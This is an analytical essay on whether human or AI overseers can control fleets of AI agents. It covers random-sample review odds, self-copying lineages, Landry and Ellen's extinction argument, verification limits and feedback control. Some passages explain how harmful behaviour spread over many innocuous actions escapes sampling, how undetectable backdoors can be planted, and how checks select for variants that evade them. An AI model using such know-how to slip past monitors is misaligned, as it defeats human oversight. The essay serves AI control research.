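Overseers who can't read everything often review a random sample. Suppose they review 1 per cent of actions and recognise any part of a harmful behaviour they see. They will miss a single harmful action 99 per cent of the time. If the behaviour is spread over 100 actions, the chance that none is reviewed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The reviewer of forty agents from the earlier example, who could check only one action in 240, would miss the 100-action behaviour 66 per cent of the time.

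If a reviewer checks a random 1 per cent of agents' actions, the chance of missing a harmful behaviour that involves 100 actions is 37 per cent. Checking 3 per cent lowers it to 5 per cent. These figures assume that the reviewer can recognise the behaviour from a single action, but each action may look harmless on its own, as when one agent reads a confidential file and another sends an email. If the reviewer has to see at least two of the 100 actions to recognise the behaviour, a 1 per cent sample misses it 74 per cent of the time.

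Sampling is more likely to detect a lineage as it grows, because more copies leave more traces, but there are then also more copies to deal with. Suppose a lineage starts with one copy and doubles at the end of every hour, and each copy takes one recognisable action an hour. After six hours the copies have taken 63 actions, and a 1 per cent sample has a 53 per cent chance of including none of them. The chance of detection passes one half during the seventh hour, when 64 copies are running. If the response takes another six hours, there will be 4,096 copies to deal with.

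Overseers could improve on this by reviewing more actions or responding faster. Reviewing 10 per cent of actions instead of 1 per cent gives them even odds of detection by the third hour, when four copies are running. By the time the response takes effect, there are 256. If they keep the 1 per cent sample but halve the response time to three hours, that number is 512. In this example, the faster response reduces the number of copies nearly as much as ten times the reviewing, and may well be cheaper.

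### The slow chief executive

In his essay *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compares controlling superintelligence to running a company as a human chief executive who is much slower than the company. In Clark's (2025) summary in *Import AI 435*, the executive runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so several working weeks pass during a night's sleep. The staff mean well, but they can't keep waiting for someone so rarely available, so they find bureaucratic ways around the executive and transfer as much authority as they can to themselves. Aguirre concludes that the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought between humans and superintelligence makes control "either impossible or meaningless".

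The speed ratio alone doesn't establish this. While the executive slept for eight hours, 400 hours would pass at the company. A problem that doubled every 168-hour company week would be about five times as large by morning, but one that doubled every company year would have grown by only 3 per cent. Problems that the staff corrected themselves wouldn't need the executive's attention. So the analogy works only if some serious problems grow quickly relative to the executive's absences. That premise is plausible for software that can copy itself, but it has to be argued for each kind of harm.

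The part about staff going around the executive seems stronger to me than the part about speed, and it goes beyond the data-rate theorem.

The theorem treats the controller's channel and actions as fixed, but the staff in the analogy change both. They decide what goes into the executive's reports, and they reclassify decisions so that fewer need a signature. Even an executive with ample bandwidth could lose control this way.

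One reply is that the company could be unable to act without the signature. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that mandatory authorisation delays hold back superintelligent agents more than others, because efficient agents spend less time on unproductive search that could overlap with the wait. Suppose a permit takes 30 days. A human team that needs 100 days of trial and error can apply at the start and lose no time, but an agent that could finish in two days has to wait another 28. While an action awaits authorisation, the harm it would have done doesn't grow, so a slow overseer delays the action without losing control of it.

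This reply works for actions that can't happen without approval, such as a hardware purchase that needs a human signature. It requires somebody to decide beforehand which actions need approval, which gets harder as agents find new ways to do things. It also requires companies to keep insisting on approval when waiting is expensive and their competitors don't wait. Aguirre expects competition and economic pressure to push them toward delegation. Whether he is right depends on institutions and incentives, so calculations about bits can't settle it.

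### Auditing once

An audit at a single point in time is an extreme case of slow oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that such an audit, on its own, is the wrong kind of regulator for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths, because it acts once while the fleet keeps producing new behaviour. Its author, Jeroen Janssen, calls this an application of Ashby's law, not an information-theoretic proof, and grades the claim as a defensible but contestable inference.

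The data-rate theorem can supply the missing proof for a fleet whose deviations grow. An audit that measures a deviation to one part in a million provides about 20 bits. If the deviation doubles every hour, those bits are used up in 20 hours. The audit also provides no information about disturbances that arrive after it. As time passes, the average information rate from a single audit falls toward zero bits an hour, but stabilizing any unstable system requires a positive rate.

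The proof doesn't cover a fleet whose deviations die out by themselves, so a single audit might be enough for such a fleet. Freezing the agents' weights and deleting their notes would bring a fleet closer to that condition but wouldn't guarantee it, because what an agent reads while it works can still change its behavior in new ways. An audit can also put a lasting mechanism in place, such as a spending cap that blocks every later payment above a set amount. Janssen's argument doesn't apply in that case, because the audit is no longer the only mechanism.

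## What is the argument that oversight must eventually fail?

Landry and Ellen argue that no mechanism, from a spending cap to a superintelligent overseer, can keep a self-sustaining population of AI components safe for humans indefinitely. They reason that an overseer can correct only the effects it tracks, while natural selection works through every effect that helps a component last or multiply. Will Petillo summarises the argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit. Petillo tries only to show that the argument is plausible, and doesn't say whether he believes it.

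### The steps

Petillo's summary and Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* lay out roughly these steps:

1. To control an effect, an overseer has to detect it, model its causes, simulate what will follow, evaluate the result and correct it. Each of these tasks has limits, so some effects escape.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself keeps producing new variants, and nobody can foresee everything they will do.
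3. Selection acts on these variants through all their physical effects, including effects that the overseer doesn't track.
4. Variants whose untracked effects help them persist therefore accumulate.
5. Stopping this accumulation would take more control than any system can have.
6. The conditions that suit artificial components would kill humans, who can't compete with them.
7. Self-sustaining AI will therefore eventually kill all humans, whatever goals its designers gave it.

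Ellen adds that losses compound across the five tasks of control. An overseer that handles 90 per cent of the effects reaching each task corrects only 59 per cent of them overall. Even at 99 per cent per task, about 5 per cent go uncorrected.

Suppose an industry without human workers makes its own chips, pumps and robots. Its overseer monitors fifty pollutants known to harm people. One plant tries a pump seal that lasts twice as long as the old one but sheds a compound that isn't on the list. Plants reorder whichever parts fail least often, so after a few years the seal and the compound are everywhere, though every monitored pollutant is still within its limit. If the overseer adds the compound to the list, the plants will switch to the next most durable seal, which may shed something else.

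Nothing in this story planned to poison anyone, and this lack of intent separates substrate-needs convergence from the better-known idea of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like computing power, because these help with almost any plan. Ellen's argument would apply even to an AI whose plans were entirely benevolent.

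### Centuries, not months

*Limits to Control*, a page that defines the terms of this research, restricts the argument to "fully autonomous AI", meaning artificial components that keep learning from their environment and maintaining themselves without needing humans or any other organic life. AI counts as safe if conditions on Earth stay within the range humans need to survive. The page defines the long term as forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice.

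The argument doesn't depend on a single superintelligent agent, since a fully automated economy would qualify. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among such components would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in less than 500 years. He gives reasons for expecting it to be fast, such as exact digital copying and hardware that can reproduce in days to months, but no calculation. At one generation a month, 500 years would allow 6,000 generations, which would take humans about 150,000 years. That is plenty of time for selection to change a population, but we can't infer the direction of that change from the number of generations.

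No AI today is self-sustaining. The forty agents in the earlier example run on chips that people make, in buildings that people power and repair. Ellen himself treats this dependence as a safeguard. A chip factory that killed too many workers or suppliers would have to close, so people can mostly live with the factories that exist. The argument that oversight must eventually fail concerns what happens once this dependence has ended, so it gives no reason to think a company can't oversee its agents for the next six months.

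### Why control might fall behind

Ellen makes three claims to explain why the available control would fall short. He has in mind an AI that monitors its own components, because no human could inspect them all.

Ellen first claims that it takes several units of code to monitor one. An AI needs many circuits to work out even roughly what one circuit does to its surroundings, and those circuits have side effects that need monitoring too. He concludes that no system can detect and correct all the side effects of its own parts. This is convincing for *all* side effects, but a monitor that looks for one kind of error can be far smaller than what it monitors. For example, one extra bit can record whether a block of a thousand bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, which is enough to reveal a flip in any one of them. How quickly the resources needed to monitor the monitors add up depends on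 how much each check requires.

Ellen accepts that error correction works well for stored bits, but argues that errors become harder to define at higher levels. A bit is wrong if it differs from the original, but when a neural network has just learned something new, there is no original to compare it with. He also cites a result showing that a saboteur who controls a network's random starting values can plant a hidden behaviour that an inspector can't feasibly find, even with full access to the network's internals. This shows how badly inspection can fail, but not that selection, which has no saboteur's plan, would produce anything so well hidden.

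The second claim is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and the number of larger groups rises even faster. Since a more capable AI generally needs more components, Ellen infers that greater capability makes an AI worse at tracking its own workings. The counting is right, but many possible interactions never happen, and designers can prevent others. If twenty components can exchange messages only through a central hub, there are twenty links to watch instead of 190. But the components could still affect one another through heat or the outside world, and Ellen's argument covers those effects too.

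His third claim is that measurement lags behind change. Inspecting new code takes many clock cycles, and by the time the inspection ends, the code's effects may have spread too far to correct. The AI can't pause all its code during the inspection, because the inspector is code too. If it pauses only the new code, it can't observe how that code interacts with everything else.

A lag is dangerous only if harm grows quickly relative to it, as the earlier calculations about delay showed. If the compound from the pump seals doubles in the environment every ten years, an inspection that takes a week is fast enough, however many clock cycles a computer completes in that week. The claim is stronger for harms that spread through software in seconds, but it does little to support an argument about centuries of slow poisoning.

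### From some effects to lethal effects

The premise that some effects escape control has the most support. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on several fields to argue that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues the same about "complete control", under which an AI's actions are fully predictable and always meet its safety requirements. Those are very high standards, and a system can fall short of them without killing anyone, as most dogs do.

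Landry and Ellen's argument that uncontrolled effects lead to extinction requires effects that escape correction, help components persist, harm people, and keep doing so until nobody is left. Even an astronomical number of uncontrolled effects may include none that meet all of these conditions.

Ellen replies that an overseer that removes every harmful variant it detects leaves the undetected ones to multiply, so its checks select for variants that can escape them. He also expects the checks to become less common. If they slow the growth of the components that carry them, components without checks will leave more copies. He compares such checks to a faulty immune system that attacks healthy gut bacteria.

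How many harmful variants survive depends on whether inspections share a blind spot. Suppose ten harmful variants appear each year and the first inspection misses 1 per cent of them. Over 300 years, about thirty get through. If each is then inspected every year, with an independent one-in-two chance of detection each time, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that any of the thirty will last ten years. But if every inspection checks for the same fifty pollutants and the thirty variants release only a fifty-first, all thirty pass every time.

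The search is a real problem, and a small gap can matter a great deal over centuries. But selection favours durable seals, and the poisoning is only a by-product. By-products that threaten everyone are hard to overlook. An overseer that monitored people's health as well as the listed pollutants could notice the fifty-first compound when people fell ill, even if it knew nothing about pump seals. This wouldn't help if the harm took decades to appear, as it does with asbestos, or if nobody could remove the seals once people fell ill. The argument is therefore much more plausible for slow, irreversible harms than for harms that appear early and stop when their cause is removed.

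### Do machines need a world that kills us?

Petillo considers it uncontroversial that machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and points out that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that are deadly to humans. But chip factories keep the heat and chemicals inside their equipment, and people live nearby. Ellen notes that hardware can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than humans can. But hardware can withstand a condition without needing it. Chips that survive at 80°C don't benefit from a planet at 80°C, and most electronics last longer when kept cool.

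Ellen acknowledges that an AI could measure temperature and pressure and control them locally. He relies instead on countless other conditions that components would need and that no overseer could track. The argument works only if at least one of these conditions is lethal, favoured by selection and beyond correction, and their number alone doesn't establish that.

The argument might need only the weaker premise that selection favours methods that use the fewest resources. Sealing a furnace or filtering a chimney takes resources, and machines that don't depend on people gain nothing by doing it. Selection could therefore make the planet uninhabitable even if no machine needed it to be. Petillo makes a related point about industry today, that people have a reason to stop short of destroying their environment because they would die with it, while self-sustaining AI would have no such reason.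 Someone would still have to show that overseers couldn't keep the filters in place.

### Can an overseer see it coming?

One commenter on Ellen's essay objected that a single aligned superintelligence, meaning one that wants what humans want, would notice this danger and choose a policy that avoids it. For example, it could design a successor with such good error correction that its code would almost never be corrupted. Ellen replied that this assumes the ability he disputes. Error-correcting codes can preserve a message exactly, but they can't predict whether a newly learned behaviour will have lethal effects in fifty years.

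The reply is fair about error correction, but an AI that accepted the argument would have simpler options, such as refusing to automate the last few jobs that machines need humans for. It would then never become self-sustaining, and the argument wouldn't apply to it. Petillo answers that someone else would probably build an AI without that restraint. He may be right, but that is a prediction about competition and doesn't follow from any limit on control.

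### Porter's objection

The commenter Mitchell Porter, who debated Ellen at length, accepts that substrate needs exert a real pressure on machines but sees no reason why it must always overcome control. He thinks that whether an intelligent system can manage its own evolution depends on the system and its world. It clearly can in some toy worlds. For example, a world of a hundred machines might have a checker that nothing can alter, and the checker might allow a new machine only if it matches the original bit for bit. No variant would ever be copied, so selection could not change the population. Control is therefore logically possible, and anyone who argues that it must fail has to identify what makes it impossible in our world.

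Porter also gives human examples of restraint. Parents toilet-train children, and most Hindus in India have declined to eat cows for a very long time. A civilisation of machines might have a similar taboo against exploiting the Earth. He adds that engineers can install many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. If ten independent safeguards each fail in one year out of ten, all ten fail in the same year about once in ten billion years.

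Ellen answers that redundancy suits systems that change little, such as aircraft software. When machines keep learning, they behave in ways that the designers of the safeguards never considered, so the safeguards may all fail for the same reason. As for the cows, he says that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that cows and humans need almost the same environment. He also argues that almost all machines would have to show restraint, since a single group that kept expanding could kill everyone.

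His last answer is the best one. India's taboo on slaughtering cows has survived some violations, but a taboo among machines might not survive a few. Even so, this answer doesn't rule out control, because the machines that kept the taboo could stop the ones that broke it, at least while the offenders were few.

Ellen says that control works only through a system's sensors, processors and actuators, whereas evolution works through all of the system's physical interactions. He asks anyone who disagrees to show first that the selection of harmful effects is simple enough for the machinery to model and correct. But a larger range of effects doesn't make evolution stronger at every point, and an overseer may need to control only a few points, such as the copying of new components. Someone who claims that control is impossible also has to support that claim, not leave critics to prove that control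 is possible. People who want to build self-sustaining AI do have to make a case that it would be safe, but they would have to do so even without Ellen's argument, because the stakes are high.

Porter thinks these considerations could at most show that control is unachievable in practice. Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. If so, his policy advice doesn't depend on proving that control is impossible. He also reported that a reader of the exchange found the claim that evolution would overwhelm control "more asserted than proven".

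### Small errors

A commenter on Petillo's summary doubted that small errors must add up to disaster. The commenter argued that people keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by adding backups and staying well within safe limits, and that a superintelligence should do this better. Petillo replied that this objection rejects the premise that the control needed exceeds the control available, and agreed that the conclusion fails without that premise. Ellen accepted that engineers have achieved such low failure rates but questioned whether this success would carry over to code and hardware that keep changing.

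Another reply in the same discussion gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door panel in flight in 2024, even though two earlier crashes had led to closer scrutiny. Small lapses on the factory floor had combined into a failure that the company's procedures should have prevented. This shows that control sometimes fails where nobody is looking. However, the aircraft landed safely and regulators grounded similar ones for inspection, so the case also shows people catching an error before it got worse.

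Petillo supports the disputed premise with an analogy. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the motions of its atoms average out, but when three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in a simulation grow exponentially. He suggests that if the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, no AI can model it well enough to control its own effects.

*Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, a 2025 essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, answers this argument with the example of rockets, which reach their destinations by continually correcting their course, without anyone having to predict the whole flight exactly. The data-rate theorem supports this point. It shows that a controller can contain exponential growth if it receives enough information at each step, so chaos alone doesn't make control impossible. Evolution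 might make it impossible, because an evolving population can change the parts that do the steering, while a rocket's thrusters stay the same during the flight.

### What has been proved?

Ellen left formal reasoning out of *The Control Problem* to keep it short, and Petillo describes a proof of the disputed premise as beyond the scope of his summary. The steps differ a good deal in how much support they have:

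| Step | Formal support |
|---|---|
| Some effects escape every controller | Proofs for particular settings, such as Ashby's table game |
| Variants that leave more copies accumulate | Cadotte's proof for rates of unauthorised copying |
| The control needed exceeds the control available | Asserted, with no published proof |
| What suits the surviving components kills humans | Asserted, with examples |
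| Extinction takes less than 500 years | Landry's estimate, reported without a calculation |

In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), Ellen wrote that nobody had yet proved in mathematical notation, from empirically sound premises, that advanced AI is uncontainable. He said Landry had already formalised the reasoning, but in a mix of computer programs and analytical language that other researchers couldn't easily check. Ellen therefore recruited people to work with the futures researcher Anders Sandberg on turning it into mathematics, and expected a draft paper by April 2025.

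Their toy model takes its name from hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that changing one bit of the input changes the output unpredictably. Suppose an AI can produce any string of 1,000 bits, and half of the strings are lethal. A controller has to check only one bit if the lethal strings are those that begin with a 1. But if a good hash function determines which strings are lethal, the controller can't tell whether a string is lethal without computing the function. Sandberg suggests studying how much a controller can achieve as the AI's behaviour becomes more complex and more thoroughly mixed.

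A theorem of this kind would not show how closely the real world resembles a hash function. Air that people can't breathe is easy to recognise, but a series of actions that will produce it fifty years later may not be. The theorem would apply to human survival only if dangerous and harmless actions were so mixed together that no simple rule, such as a limit on emissions, could separate them.

The work continued at a workshop at the University of Louisville on 11–13 June 2025, where the organisers expected Yampolskiy, Sandberg and Landry. On its page *Limits to Control Workshop*, the host, Horizon Omega, treats the idea that people can keep enough control over increasingly autonomous AI as a hypothesis that needs serious investigation. Sandberg was to ask in his talk about the theoretical limits to control, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The page also lists a forthcoming paper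 on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, which does not seem to have been published by December 2026. Even a proof that AI is uncontainable would not complete the argument, because Ellen's 2024 plan left the convergence on human extinction for later work.

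## Can indirect and delayed effects be predicted or corrected?

In the earlier story about pump seals, nobody had worked out what compound a new seal would shed or what it would do to people. Landry and Ellen think no overseer can avoid such failures, because it must model an effect before correcting it, and there are far too many effects to model. How much a controller has to model is an old question in cybernetics, and Ashby gave one of the best-known answers.

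### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. They call this rule for choosing responses a model.

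The proof starts by supposing that an optimal regulator responds to a certain state sometimes with A and sometimes with B. If A and B led to different outcomes, the regulator could use one of them slightly more often and make the distribution of outcomes more uneven. That would lower its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. A and B must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can drop one of them without changing the result. Repeating this for every state leaves one response per state.

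The paper's title suggests much more than this. For example, the operator with a single pause button follows a rule that maps the fleet's 41 states to two responses. That rule counts as a model even though it ignores which agent is misbehaving. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. Their theorem doesn't cover regulators that are good enough but not optimal. The regulator's rule also doesn't have to include anything about the future, since it only connects a state with a response.

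In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021, posted as johnswentworth), the AI researcher John Wentworth says the theorem's 1970 paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. Another post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, finds the theorem correct but trivial. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) still uses a stronger reading, treating a one-to-one match between the states of regulator and system as the ideal, whereas the 1970 proof allows many system states to share one response.

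Wentworth repaired the theorem by making the regulator's task harder. In this version, the regulator must compress data about the system into a limited memory before it learns which goal to pursue. If the possible goals are varied enough, the memory has to keep all the information the data contain about the system, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. An overseer who knows exactly which fifty pollutants matter can manage with fifty narrow rules, but one who will learn only later which effects matter faces Wentworth's harder task.

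Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, found a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They call a regulator good if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief about its surroundings, and these beliefs change consistently as readings come in. For example, an observer can interpret a thermostat's "heater on" state as a belief that the bath is cool. But the model these beliefs form may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open with only one internal state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

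None of these results shows that an overseer has to simulate everything an AI population does. Some controls can work without predicting what an agent will do. A spending cap, for example, limits how much an agent spends regardless of what it is buying.

### Counting interactions

When an overseer does need to predict effects, there can seem to be too many combinations to test. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 groups of three. An overseer that tested one combination a second would finish the pairs in six days and the groups of three in a little over five years. It could never test the groups of every size, because there are about 10³⁰¹ of them.

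Most of these combinations may not matter. If each component interacts directly with only ten others, that leaves 5,000 pairs, or 1 per cent of the total, and at most 45,000 groups of three in which one component interacts directly with both of the others. But a disturbance in one component could still reach as many as 910 others within three steps.

Whether a disturbance still matters when it reaches distant systems depends on the strength of the links. If each system has ten links and each link passes on 5 per cent of a disturbance, the first step passes on half of it in total and each later step halves that again. All the indirect effects together then add up to no more than the original disturbance. If each link passes on 20 per cent, the total doubles at every step for as long as the effects keep adding up. The total shrinks at each step when the number of links per system times the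 share each passes on is less than one. An overseer can then ignore distant effects with little risk, unless a small effect is enough to trigger something large.

Even a system in which everything affects everything else may be easy to summarise. If a thousand agents draw on one electricity supply, each agent's use affects all the others, so all 499,500 pairs interact. But an overseer who wants to prevent a blackout needs to watch only the total load. The number of interactions is a better guide to the difficulty of oversight when the interactions are strong, specific to particular combinations and impossible to summarise like this. Somebody would have to find out how many interactions in an AI population are of that kind.

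### Prediction horizons

Prediction can fail even in a system with very few parts. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. The time this takes is the prediction horizon:

horizon = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Here λ is the growth rate of the error. If errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every day, λ is 1 per day. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely then extends the forecast by ln 1,000, or about seven days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another seven days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10¹⁵⁸ times more precise, which no instrument could provide.

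This limits detailed forecasts more than forecasts of totals and averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, an overseer might be unable to predict which plants will buy the new pump seal but still predict fairly well how much of the compound a million seals will release, provided the overseer knows the compound exists.

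### Effects nobody considered

Petillo distinguishes two ways of losing control. In one, designers understand a domain and choose a goal within it, but build something that misses the goal. In the other, they attend to a small part of the world and build something with consequences far beyond it. Jet aircraft illustrate both. Engineers have mostly prevented crashes, but have put much less effort into controlling how jets affect society or how the technology develops. Some of those effects then change the engineers' own aims, as when military uses lead to new kinds of jet.

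He thinks sceptics about substrate-needs convergence are usually thinking of the first kind of failure, so they point to the low failure rates that engineers achieve. To anticipate the second kind, an overseer would have to model the whole world, including itself. Any simplification makes the model less accurate, and in a chaotic world the errors may compound.

The distinction is useful, but the jet example is weak evidence that people *can't* control wider effects. People often neglect a side effect because it harms someone else. Governments have limited the noise of new jets since about 1970, and manufacturers have made them much quieter. This didn't require a model of the whole world, because people living near airports could hear the noise. Petillo's argument is stronger for effects with no obvious victims, or whose victims can't tell what is harming them.

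Ellen's hashiness model, introduced earlier, describes a different obstacle, which is that some processes have no known shortcut. A bank can use one formula to find the balance of a savings account after a million interest payments. But if you apply a good hash function to its own output a million times, the only known way to get the result is to carry out every step. If an AI's effects were like this, predicting them would take at least as much computation as producing them, and an overseer could learn what the AI does only by running it.

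That wouldn't make oversight impossible. An overseer can sometimes run a copy of the software in a sandbox first, though a sandbox can't reproduce fifty years of the outside world. A process that nobody can predict may also have predictable limits. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces an unpredictable result that is always 256 bits long. An agent might likewise spend money in ways that nobody foresees without ever exceeding its cap.

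AI models also can't be entirely like hash functions. Training improves a model through many small adjustments, which works only if small changes usually have small effects. A hash function is designed to prevent this. AI's effects on the world could still be more like a hash function than the models are.

### Verifying a fixed system

An overseer would have less need to predict particular effects if someone could prove in advance that a system will never do certain harmful things. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can reliably prove this for AI general enough to run any program.

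Suppose first that the system never changes. If there is no limit to the number of different inputs it can receive, it falls under a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Real computers are finite, and an algorithm can check any single finite system by going through all its states, but this may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. No algorithm can check a safety property across finite systems of every size, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

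These results concern a verifier that has to be right about every possible system. They leave open whether people can verify one particular system, or build one that is easy to verify. In 2009, for example, researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. A general AI would be far harder to verify, but for reasons other than Rice's theorem, such as the lack of a precise specification of "doesn't harm people".

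### Verifying a system that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita then lets the system rewrite itself according to a fixed, computable rule. For certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a rewrite will preserve its safety status. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Safety depends only on what a program does, and a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe.
- The behaviour of the rewritten program depends only on the behaviour of the original, whatever its code looks like.
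- The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and doesn't make the program that never answers safe.

The paper concludes that even someone who knows the present version is safe can't compute whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow for every rule of this kind. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule deletes all its answers except one. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe can tell that the next version won't be. No algorithm can decide, however, whether the present version is safe.

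The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers "0" to input 0, and its successor will be safe only if the present version eventually stops when given input 1. We can't tell from the present version's safety whether it will stop on input 1, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a system can get a lasting certificate of safety only once its behaviour has stopped changing. But a system could keep changing under a spending cap that it can't alter and that applies to every version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts such exceptions, which require restricting how the system may change, and adds that the results don't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe.

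An overseer could inspect each update before accepting it, instead of predicting a whole series of changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automated gate can accept every update that is an improvement and reject every one that isn't, if it has to work for all programs. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. They have checked their main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they may be wrong up to a third of the time.

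This is less worrying for safety than it sounds, because an overseer can give up one of the two demands. A gate that rejects everything never lets a bad update through. More usefully, a gate could accept only updates that come with a proof that they are improvements. It would miss infinitely many good updates but accept no bad ones. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a human, though a human wouldn't necessarily do better.

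Moser and colleagues show that a gate can meet both demands if it considers a limited number of proposals and judges each by a test with a time limit. But the test can then miss whatever happens after the limit. Suppose an AI solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. An update makes it solve one task within the limit but fail another. The score rises to 1, but the AI now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, it scores 5 but can solve only five tasks.

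Every decision is correct according to the test, and no deception is involved. A gate that monitors each new pump seal for a year could go wrong in the same way if the harm takes ten years to appear. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in their example.

### Feedback without prediction

The main reply to these limits is that a controller can often correct an effect that nobody predicted. Suppose a draught would hold a water bath 2 degrees below its target. A controller that adds 1 degree of heating for each degree of present error leaves the bath 1 degree too cold, because the heater stays on only while some error remains. Integral control solves this by adding up past errors. If the controller increases the heating each minute by half the current error, the error falls from 2 degrees to 1, then to 0.5,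 and to about 0.002 after ten minutes. This works without identifying whether the cause was a draught, a weak heater or colder water.

Integral control cannot perfectly cancel every disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares the good regulator theorem with the internal model principle, which control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s. According to that principle, a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. The running total in integral control serves as that copy when the disturbance is constant. If the draught instead strengthens by 0.1 degrees every minute, the same controller stays 0.2 degrees behind. If it doubles in strength every minute, the error eventually doubles every minute too.

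Feedback needs far less precision than forecasting, provided it can keep up with the disturbance. When errors grow e-fold daily, extending a forecast by a year takes about 527 extra bits of precision at the start, a factor of roughly 10¹⁵⁸. By the data-rate theorem, a controller that can push the system back needs only a little more than 1.44 bits of information a day for each growing deviation. The total over the year is about the same, but no single measurement has to be extraordinarily precise.

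Beren Millidge, whose 2025 essay made the rocket comparison mentioned earlier, thinks this is how people should keep AI aligned while it improves itself. They would start with a fairly well-aligned model, test it after each round of changes, and retrain it when it drifts. Controllers can be much simpler than the systems they control and don't need an exact theory of how those systems behave. But he says they do need a measurable target, tests that cover the ways a model could drift, and interventions that reliably push it in the intended direction.

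People have some advantages here that rocket engineers lack. They can inspect every number inside a model, though they don't yet understand most of what they see. They can also pause the model while they test it. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that starts using a new version before the check is complete will act unchecked until then, and waiting for the check to finish avoids this.

But the analogy assumes the measurements stay accurate. Repeated testing and retraining can favour models that merely do well on the tests, whereas a rocket doesn't learn which course readings satisfy its engineers. Simple controllers also work best near a point where small corrections have predictable effects. Millidge's plan therefore seems much more promising for a series of modest updates than for a sudden jump to a very different kind of system.

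### Effects that feedback misses

Conant and Ashby considered control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before the controller can respond. They contrasted it with a cow's body, which produces more heat when icy air reaches the skin, before the blood has cooled. An overseer could likewise act on causes, for example by reviewing each new material before a plant uses it. But the cow's reflex works because cold air reliably cools blood. If nobody knows what a new compound does, the reviewer still has to predict its effects.

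Feedback and later review cannot help if the first error can't be undone. An overseer has to prevent outcomes such as human extinction by predicting them or by ruling out whole classes of action that might lead to them.

Feedback cannot correct effects that no sensor registers. An integral controller connected to a thermometer will never detect that the bath is full of chlorine, however many readings it adds up. Monitoring people's health, as suggested earlier for the pump seals, would help only after the harm had begun.

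Long delays can make feedback fail even when the sensors work and harm doesn't grow by itself. If the water bath's thermometer readings arrive three minutes late, the integral controller keeps adding heat after the bath has warmed up. The temperature swings to 2.5 degrees too hot, then 3 degrees too cold, then more than 3.5 degrees too hot. A more cautious controller would avoid these swings but correct errors more slowly.

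With the pump seals, the delay is between exposure and illness. Suppose the compound reaches 1,000 new people a year and makes them ill after twenty years. By the time the first people fall ill, 20,000 people have been exposed. Banning the seal that day or pausing the AI that chose it wouldn't help them, because the compound is already in their bodies.

People have sometimes corrected a delayed effect in time. Manufacturers introduced CFCs as safe refrigerants around 1930. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut their use. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. This correction was possible because someone understood enough chemistry to look for the problem and because the damage was reversible. It didn't require anyone to foresee the problem when CFCs were introduced.

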